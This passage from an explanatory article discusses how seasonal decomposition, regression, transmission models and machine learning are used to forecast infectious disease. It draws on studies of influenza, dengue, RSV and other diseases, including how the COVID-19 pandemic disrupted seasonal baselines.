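The approach in the last row avoids the immunity problem by stopping before the epidemic has used up many susceptibles. Shaman and colleagues' study of onset dates does the same. But the estimates are less precise because each winter provides only one onset. Imai and colleagues had ten onsets, and their analysis of onset dates alone could not determine even the direction of the temperature effect. Shaman and colleagues had more than a thousand, which allowed them to detect a small effect.

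Adding past cases to the regression also changes what it estimates. Suppose cold weather three weeks ago caused more infections, which led to more cases last week and this week. A regression that includes last week's count removes the part of the effect that passed through last week's cases. That is appropriate for estimating how cold affects transmission, but it understates the total number of cases the cold spell caused.

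Imai and colleagues said their proposals needed further testing, perhaps by simulation. Gemo and colleagues have since tested the adjustment for the previous week's count, together with a smooth function of time, and found that it was not enough. They did not test the sum of past cases, which they note requires detailed knowledge of how long immunity lasts. The dispute over cholera shows that this knowledge can be hard to obtain.

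### What transmission models add

A transmission model calculates the numbers of infected and susceptible people each week and includes weather through its effect on the transmission rate. A shortage of susceptible people can therefore explain a fall in cases even when the weather favours the disease. The TSIR model works similarly, using reconstructed numbers of susceptible people, and Gemo and colleagues point out that their control regression is essentially of this type.

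In Barrero Guevara and colleagues' simulations of an infection with an R0 of 1.25 in Lübeck, a regression with a smooth function of time estimated the temperature effect with an average error of 40%. When they fitted a transmission model to simulations of a similar infection there, the error was 10%. The fitted model left out some of the randomness in the simulated epidemics, but its basic equations were correct, which an analyst of real data can't count on.

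Even the transmission model had an average error of 45% for relative humidity in Lübeck, because humidity varies little there and tends to fall when temperature rises. In Bogotá, where temperature is nearly constant, the error for humidity was 20%. Combining data from places with different climates can therefore help separate the effects of weather variables that move together in one place.

Some researchers first estimate the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each current case infects, and then regress it on weather. This accounts for the number of current infections but not the number of susceptible people. In simulations by Barrero Guevara and colleagues, this method generally did better than regressing case counts on weather, but its errors were still very large.

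A transmission model can still fail if conditions change. *The changing relationship between Cholera and interannual climate variables in Kolkata* describes a model of cholera in Dhaka that included El Niño. The model predicted a large outbreak in 2016, after a strong El Niño, but cases that year were below average. The modellers suspected that the reasons were better flood control and a decline of the bacteria in the environment.

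Gemo and colleagues recommend that analysts who want to use regression anyway test it first on simulated data. If the duration of immunity and the typical age at infection are reasonably well known, the analyst can simulate the disease in the local climate with a chosen weather effect, apply the planned regression, and compare the estimate with the chosen effect. The same test would work for STL residuals.

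## How are the parts turned into a forecast, and how accurate is it?

A forecast from decomposition needs only past counts. The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Subtract the seasonal component from the data, and forecast the resulting seasonally adjusted series with a method that ignores seasons.
2. Repeat the latest year of seasonal values for as long as the forecast runs.
3. Add the two together.

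With a multiplicative decomposition, the analyst divides in the first step and multiplies in the last.

Several methods work for the first step. The naive method repeats the last adjusted value. A random walk with drift starts from the same value and adds the average change per period so far. Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing, works like Holt-Winters but without the seasonal component. OTexts describes an R function, `stlf`, that runs the whole procedure and uses exponential smoothing by default. Some companies use this routinely for all their operational forecasts.

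### The next four quarters

The invented twelve-quarter series shows how a past outbreak affects a forecast. Its true seasonal values are +30, −10, −40 and +20, starting with winter. Because of one outbreak of 24 cases in quarter 7, the classical method estimated +27, −13, −31 and +17. The table compares two forecasts with the counts expected without another outbreak.

| Quarter | Season | Expected count | Forecast with the true trend | Forecast with a random walk with drift |
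|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Winter | 156 | 153 | 156 |
| 14 | Spring | 118 | 115 | 118 |
| 15 | Summer | 90 | 99 | 102 |
| 16 | Autumn | 152 | 149 | 152 |

Even an analyst who knew the true trend, 130 in quarter 15, would forecast 130 − 31 = 99 cases for that summer. This is 9 too many, because of a single outbreak two years earlier. The forecasts for the other three quarters are each 3 too low, so the total for the year is right.

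The random walk with drift has to use the adjusted data, which rise from 105 in quarter 1 to 127 in quarter 12, or 2 per quarter, the same as the true slope. But 127 is 3 above the true trend, because the autumn seasonal value is 3 too low. In the forecasts, this error and the seasonal error cancel in winter, spring and autumn, but add up to 12 cases in summer, half the size of the original outbreak.

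Brazil has the same problem on a much larger scale. It reported over 6.6 million dengue cases in 2024, its most severe epidemic in decades, according to *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*. A five-year average that includes 2024 adds a fifth of that year's excess to the forecast for a normal year.

### What happens to the residual

Some forecasters extend only the trend and the season, which amounts to setting every future residual to zero. That is the best guess if the residuals average zero and are independent of each other. If they are autocorrelated, part of the next residual is predictable. In the simplest model, the forecast for h periods ahead is

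R(t + h) = φ^h × R(t)

where φ is the autocorrelation at lag one. With φ = 0.6 and a latest residual of +50 cases, the forecasts are +30, +18 and +11 for the next three months, but only +2 for the sixth. Modelling the residual can therefore help a lot next month and hardly at all next winter. For weekly influenza in Tokyo, where Imai and colleagues found a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.88, about 60% of a residual would remain after four weeks and 4% after half a year.

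The naive method carries forward the whole adjusted value, including the latest residual. An unusual residual of +50 in the last month therefore adds 50 cases to every month of the forecast.

Neither approach suits the start of an epidemic, when an excess of 50 cases can become 100 and then 200 as infections multiply. The formula above always predicts a return towards normal, and the naive method predicts no change.

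### Why the intervals are often too narrow

OTexts computes a prediction interval for the seasonally adjusted series and adds the seasonal value to both limits. This leaves out the uncertainty in the seasonal values, on the grounds that it is usually much smaller than the uncertainty in the adjusted series.

When the season is stable and the series is long, a forecast interval based on the residuals alone is only slightly too narrow. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 20 cases and each seasonal value is an average over nine years. The standard error of each seasonal value is about 20/√9 = 6.7 cases, and the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 6.7²) = 21.1 cases, so the interval should be about 5% wider. With only two years of data, it should be 22% wider.

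A changing season causes a bigger error. Suppose the epidemic comes early in some years and late in others, and this alone makes January counts vary with a standard deviation of 60 cases. A flexible seasonal component follows each winter closely and leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 20. An interval based on those residuals is ±39 cases, but it should be about ±124 because next January's seasonal value is unknown. If the seasonal component is fixed, the residuals include the differences between winters, but a single standard deviation for the whole year makes the interval too narrow in winter and too wide in summer.

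These intervals also take the type of trend for granted, as WHO's first interval for German excess deaths did.

### Nine diseases in China

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Applications and Comparisons of Four Time Series Models in Epidemiological Surveillance Data*, compared two decomposition methods with ARIMA and a support vector machine for forecasting monthly incidence in mainland China. They fitted each method to data from 2005–2011 and forecast 2012. Both decomposition methods used the same seasonal indices, but one extended the trend as a straight line and the other used exponential smoothing. The support vector machine, a machine learning method, predicted each month from the previous twelve.

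The paper describes the decomposition as a sum of trend, seasonality and error, but in the calculation the researchers divide the data by the seasonal indices, so the method is multiplicative. They ignore the residuals.

The table gives the average percentage error of the 2012 forecasts.

| Disease | Straight line | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brucellosis | 20 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
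| Gonorrhoea | 15 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Hemorrhagic fever | 55 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Hepatitis A | 9 | 31 | 19 | 9 |
| Hepatitis B | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Scarlet fever | 18 | 59 | 176 | 33 |
| Schistosomiasis | 30 | 29 | 27 | 25 |
| Syphilis | 14 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Typhoid fever | 51 | 11 | 18 | 14 |
| Median | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the support vector machine was best in most cases. It ranked first for five diseases, but they used different error measures for rare, moderately common and common diseases. By percentage error, it came first for three diseases, ARIMA for three, exponential smoothing for two and the straight line for one. The methods' median errors are close together, and the support vector machine's main advantage is that it never had a very large error. Some differences between methods are also much smaller than the uncertainty in the errors. For brucellosis,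 the four errors are within about 5 percentage points of each other, while their standard errors are 24 to 36 points.

The largest errors occurred when the trend changed. Hemorrhagic fever in China fell from 16,129 cases in 2006 to 9,203 in 2009, then rose to 13,918 in 2012. A straight line fitted to 2005–2011 slopes downwards and predicts about 0.03 cases per 100,000 a month for 2012, roughly a third of the actual figure. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight, had an error of only 18%.

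For scarlet fever, the ranking was reversed. Incidence jumped in 2011, and methods that relied on recent data did badly. ARIMA's average error of 176% must come from forecasts that were far too high, since a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%. The straight line, which averaged the jump with six years of lower incidence, came closest. It had fitted the past data worst of the four methods, so choosing a method by fit would have ruled it out.

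The seasonal indices are also flawed, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the raw data by calendar month without first removing the trend. Syphilis was increasing quickly, and its index is 0.76 for January and 1.05 for December. Growth within the year explains about half of that difference, based on their estimate of the trend.

The study ranks four methods but does not compare them with a seasonal baseline, such as a forecast that repeats the values for 2011. It therefore does not show whether any of them is more accurate than a simple forecast.

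### A good fit is not a good forecast

Ke, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Epidemiological analysis of hemorrhagic fever with renal syndrome in China*, applied STL to monthly cases from January 2006 to June 2016. The decomposition showed a large winter peak, a smaller one in May and June, and a downward trend. They made their forecast separately, with exponential smoothing. The software compared 30 versions and selected one with an additive seasonal component and no trend. Many of the versions with a multiplicative seasonal component had enormous errors, which suggests that the software did not fit them properly, so this was not a fair comparison of additive and multiplicative seasonality.

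The reported error of 13.12% is for the data used to fit the model. Ke and colleagues also published forecasts for July to December 2016 but did not compare them with the outcomes. Errors are usually larger outside the fitted period. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the median error of exponential smoothing was 8% for the fitted years and 15% for 2012. For scarlet fever, the error rose from 13% to 59%.

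The forecasts rise from 577 cases in July to 1,725 in November, which is the normal seasonal increase. Ke and colleagues interpret them as a gradual decline and as a sign that control measures were working, but a model without a trend can't predict a decline in the underlying level. The forecasts add no evidence of a decline beyond the fall over the previous decade.

### Choosing a baseline

An error of 15% is hard to interpret without knowing how large a trivial forecast's error would have been. Evaluations of epidemic forecasts mostly compare them with one of two baselines. A seasonal baseline uses past values for the same time of year, and a last-value baseline repeats the most recent count. The last-value baseline is usually harder to beat a week ahead, while the seasonal one is harder half a year ahead.

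The accuracy of a seasonal baseline can depend on how many past years it averages. For malaria and diarrhoeal disease in Mozambique, *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health* averaged the same week over different numbers of previous years. Two years worked best, presumably because older years no longer reflected the current level.

*Mind the Baseline* compared ten baselines on forecasts submitted to COVID-19 and influenza forecasting projects. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. Some baseline choices also changed the ranking of the models. A claim that a model "beats the baseline" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which baseline was used.

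### Influenza forecasts up to three weeks ahead

The longest record comes from FluSight, a challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since the 2013–14 season. Teams submit forecasts every week, before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't adjust their models to fit it. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons. Teams forecast the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness up to 2019–20, and have forecast hospital admissions since 2021–22.

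No type of model was consistently best. In the earlier seasons, statistical models generally did better than machine learning models and mechanistic models (which simulate transmission). Hines and colleagues found no consistent difference in the recent seasons, for which they scored forecasts on the log scale. The CDC's ensemble of the teams' forecasts was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate. They may have learned from experience, but weaker teams may also have dropped out.

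Many individual models do not reliably beat simple baselines. Over seven US seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17, more than half of 22 models consistently beat the average of past seasons. For hospital admissions, 6 of 23 models beat a baseline that repeats the last observed value in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ensemble improves on that last-value baseline. The forecasts cover the current week and the next three. The table gives weighted interval scores (lower is better) for forecasts of national admissions. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95% interval.

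| Season | Ensemble's score compared with baseline | Ensemble's absolute error compared with baseline | Baseline coverage | Ensemble coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 30% lower | 15% lower | 64% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 26% lower | 14% lower | 85% | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 44% lower | 39% lower | 71% | 92% |

In the first two seasons, the ensemble's central forecast was only about 15% closer to the truth than last week's value. Much of its advantage came from better intervals. The ensemble did best in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly, which is when repeating last week's value works worst. Its 95% intervals were still too narrow in all three seasons.

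The ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts, giving every team equal weight. Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. Some version of this beat the plain median every season, but no single version did so in all of them. In 2022–23, weighted means of the national forecasts did far worse than the last-value baseline. The plain median is less vulnerable to one team's extreme forecast and doesn't require guessing which weighting will work next season.

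### Dengue forecasts up to six months ahead

Dengue forecasters often look months ahead, because spraying and other mosquito control take time to organise. Cases that far ahead depend less on the latest count and more on the season, so a seasonal average should be competitive with other forecasting methods.

The D-MOSS system has issued monthly forecasts for all 63 provinces of Vietnam since June 2019, using past cases, satellite data and seasonal climate forecasts. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) compared its real forecasts from July 2019 to September 2022 with two baselines, one of them a seasonal average of past values for the same month. D-MOSS did better on almost every measure, and its advantage over the seasonal average was greatest four to six months ahead.

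This is surprising, because information from recent cases fades with time and a forecast should drift towards the seasonal average. The climate forecasts may explain part of the larger advantage, but D-MOSS itself was most accurate one month ahead, so part of it probably comes from the baseline getting worse at longer range. The test covers little more than three years, including the pandemic, and D-MOSS performed particularly poorly on an unusually early outbreak in June 2022.

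*Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore* reports that a model that included climate and the circulating types of dengue virus was 32% better than a seasonal baseline at forecasting eight weeks ahead. The model followed the broad course of epidemics from 2009 to 2022, but around the peaks of late 2015 and 2016 it first predicted too many cases and then too few.

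Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts*, tested forecasts one to three months ahead in over 180 places, most of them provinces in Latin America and Asia. The models included a seasonal average, the last value, exponential smoothing, machine learning and a simple transmission model. The best model varied by place, but ensembles usually ranked near the top. Their average error was 38.5% of mean monthly cases at one month, 54.5% at two and 62.7% at three.

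The best single method, a regression on recent counts in the same province and others, was only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points worse. The main benefit of combining models is that forecasters don't need to know in advance which one will work in a given province. Combining also helped when the individual models were poor. When Wu and colleagues used the models without tuning them, nearly all did worse than repeating the latest count, but ensembles of the same models did better.

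Two smaller studies found that the best forecasting method depends on the place and how far ahead it forecasts. In the Mekong Delta, *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* found that an ensemble beat its component models one to three months ahead. In Bangladesh, *Tactical vs. strategic* (Fuad, Milki and Al Aziz, 2026) found that no model was best at every horizon. A seasonal ARIMA model with outside variables such as weather ranked first for forecasts one step ahead, and a neural network's intervals were unreliable during outbreaks.

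### Neural networks and pretrained models

A neural network can produce part of a decomposition forecast. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Forecasting Pediatric Fever Clinic Visits in High Frequency*, forecast hourly visits to a children's fever clinic in Hangzhou, China. They combined a forecast from STL, with daily, weekly and yearly seasons, with one from a neural network that predicts each value from earlier ones. This hybrid did best at 15 days ahead and had an overall advantage from 1 to 30 days. STL captured the regular patterns, and the network could respond to changes that are not additive.

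The method's average error at 15 days was 14.3 visits an hour, when the clinic averaged about 54. This figure may understate the method's error, because the researchers had first replaced extreme values with interpolated ones. They used the STL residual to find these values, which is a sensible way to clean up recording errors, but in a fever clinic an extreme value may be the surge that managers most need to know about.

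More complicated models do not always forecast better than simply repeating last year's figures. *Application and comparison of ARIMA, LSTM, and ARIMA-LSTM models* tested forecasts of foodborne disease in Liaoning Province, China, for 2024. Repeating the 2023 values gave an average error of 15.6%, compared with 16.4% for ARIMA and 17.2% for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

The same study reports an error of 0.08%, or 0.44 cases a month, for a hybrid of ARIMA and the LSTM. This can't be a genuine forecast, because monthly counts were in the hundreds and chance alone would move them by 20 cases or more. The hybrid's mean absolute error and root mean squared error are also identical, which happens only if every month's error is the same size. Most likely, the actual 2024 values somehow entered the calculation.

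Real-time challenges prevent such leaks. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, which completes an unfinished influenza season much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. In FluSight, it ranked 9th of 17 in 2022–23 and later fell near the bottom. It was among the top models in 2024–25, after its developers improved the method and the training data.

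Pretrained time series models instead learn from large collections of series from many fields and can then forecast a new series with little or no further training. *EpiCastBench* (2026) tested such models on many epidemic datasets and found that they had lower median errors than the simple baselines and other advanced methods. A naive baseline had the highest median error at every horizon. The pretrained models were less accurate at longer horizons, and their advantage was less consistent for short series with many zeros, which are common in small districts.

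*Chronos-2* (2026) reports a harder test, against the ensemble of RespiCast, the European counterpart of FluSight. The model had no training on disease data and used only past incidence, but its short-range forecasts were competitive with the ensemble's. A health agency without a modelling team could therefore get a useful short-term forecast from general-purpose software.

*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 deep learning models on forecasts of influenza in ten US regions, one to four weeks ahead. The paper's own model, which combines several pretrained forecasters, did best. Pretraining helped most at three and four weeks, especially when the training data came from a related process, such as influenza hospitalisations. Methods that adapt large language models did worse than models built for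 numerical data. Because the ranking covers only deep learning models, it does not show how much any of them would improve on a seasonal average.

Jafari and colleagues also criticise a benchmark behind many earlier claims about influenza. It tests forecasts on a single national series, 24 to 60 weeks ahead, which leaves few independent test periods, whereas health agencies ask for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

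### Winters without influenza, and a summer of RSV

Forecasts that repeat a seasonal pattern failed when measures against COVID-19 removed the pattern. Wagatsuma, Koolhof and Saito (2022) report in *Was the Reduction in Seasonal Influenza Transmission during 2020* that reporting clinics and hospitals in Japan averaged 9.5 influenza cases each per month in 2020, down from 28.2 over the previous six years. This 66% fall understates the change because the 2020 average includes the first weeks of the year, before the restrictions began.

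In the United States, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) was almost absent in the winter of 2020–21, then caused a large wave in the summer of 2021. A decomposition forecast made that spring would have repeated the usual summer low and predicted almost no cases for July. The wave probably came out of season partly because fewer infections in 2020 had left more people, particularly small children, without recent immunity.

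Varela-Lasheras, Perfeito and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of weather and mobility on respiratory viruses dynamics*, studied influenza, RSV and other respiratory viruses in the United States and Canada from the years before the pandemic to January 2023. In their regressions, weather had a strong effect before the pandemic and a much weaker one during it, when people's movements mattered more. The calendar and the climate had not changed, but a seasonal component estimated from earlier years described a combination of causes that no longer held.

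Dengue forecasters in the Mekong Delta also report that disrupted seasonal patterns reduced accuracy. At the Hangzhou clinic, forecasts became slightly less accurate after China relaxed its COVID-19 policy.

### What to do with the pandemic years

The abnormal years remain in the data long after the restrictions end. If a disease causes 300 cases every January for eight years and none in two pandemic Januaries, the ten-year average is 240, and a forecast based on it is 20% too low for a normal January. The summer RSV wave of 2021 makes forecasts for later summers too high.

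Analysts have several ways of dealing with this.

| Treatment | What the analyst does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Leaves the months out, or fills them with estimates | Assumes that the old pattern has returned |
| Outliers | Gives unusual months less weight | A long disruption can pull the trend with it |
| Indicator variable | Adds a term that applies only to the pandemic period | One term may not fit both missing winters and summer waves |
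| Changed season | Estimates new seasonal values for recent years | Few years of data |

Leaving years out is easiest in a regression, which does not need a continuous series. To estimate normal mortality on Réunion, *Increased Mortality Rates During the 2025 Chikungunya Epidemic in Réunion Island* fitted a trend and a seasonal pattern to data from 2010–2025, excluding 2020–2022. A structural model can also skip missing months, but the usual STL function in R needs a complete series, so the forecaster has to fill the gap first. Leaving years out is reasonable if the disease has returned to its earlier level and timing.

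Treating the affected months as outliers works for a short interruption, but a two-year absence is longer than STL's default 19-month trend window, so the trend falls almost to zero. If January is usually 200 above the trend and July 80 below it, the residuals during the absence are about −200 in January and +80 in July. The robust option might then give the winter months little weight but keep the summer months, although the whole period was abnormal.

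Forecasters can keep the pandemic data and attribute the shortfall in cases to a known cause by adding an indicator variable. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* did this for chickenpox in Nanjing, China, where an STL decomposition showed that the peaks became smaller in 2020–21 but kept their usual timing, and later recovered. If the peaks shrink by a constant percentage, a single indicator on the log scale describes the change well. This approach would have failed for RSV in 2021, when the peak moved to another season.

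A lasting change requires new seasonal values or a new level, but it is hard to recognise early. *Game Over for the Baseline* fitted Prophet, forecasting software that adds a trend and a season, to pre-pandemic US influenza hospitalisations and assumed that the old level would continue. For 2024–25, the model projected an average rate of 1.53 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 4.21. The rates in the two previous seasons were only about 0.55 above the projection, so most of the evidence for a new level comes from one severe season. A forecaster who raised the baseline to match that season would repeat the error of the twelve-quarter example.

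The right choice of years also depends on the question. *Excess mortality is not self-interpreting* discusses a dispute about whether recent high-mortality years should count towards expected deaths in 2024. Including them raises the expected number and makes 2024 look more normal. That is suitable for detecting a new departure from recent conditions, but not for checking whether mortality has returned to its pre-pandemic path. A hospital planning beds for next winter needs the recent level, even if it is still abnormal by 2019 standards.
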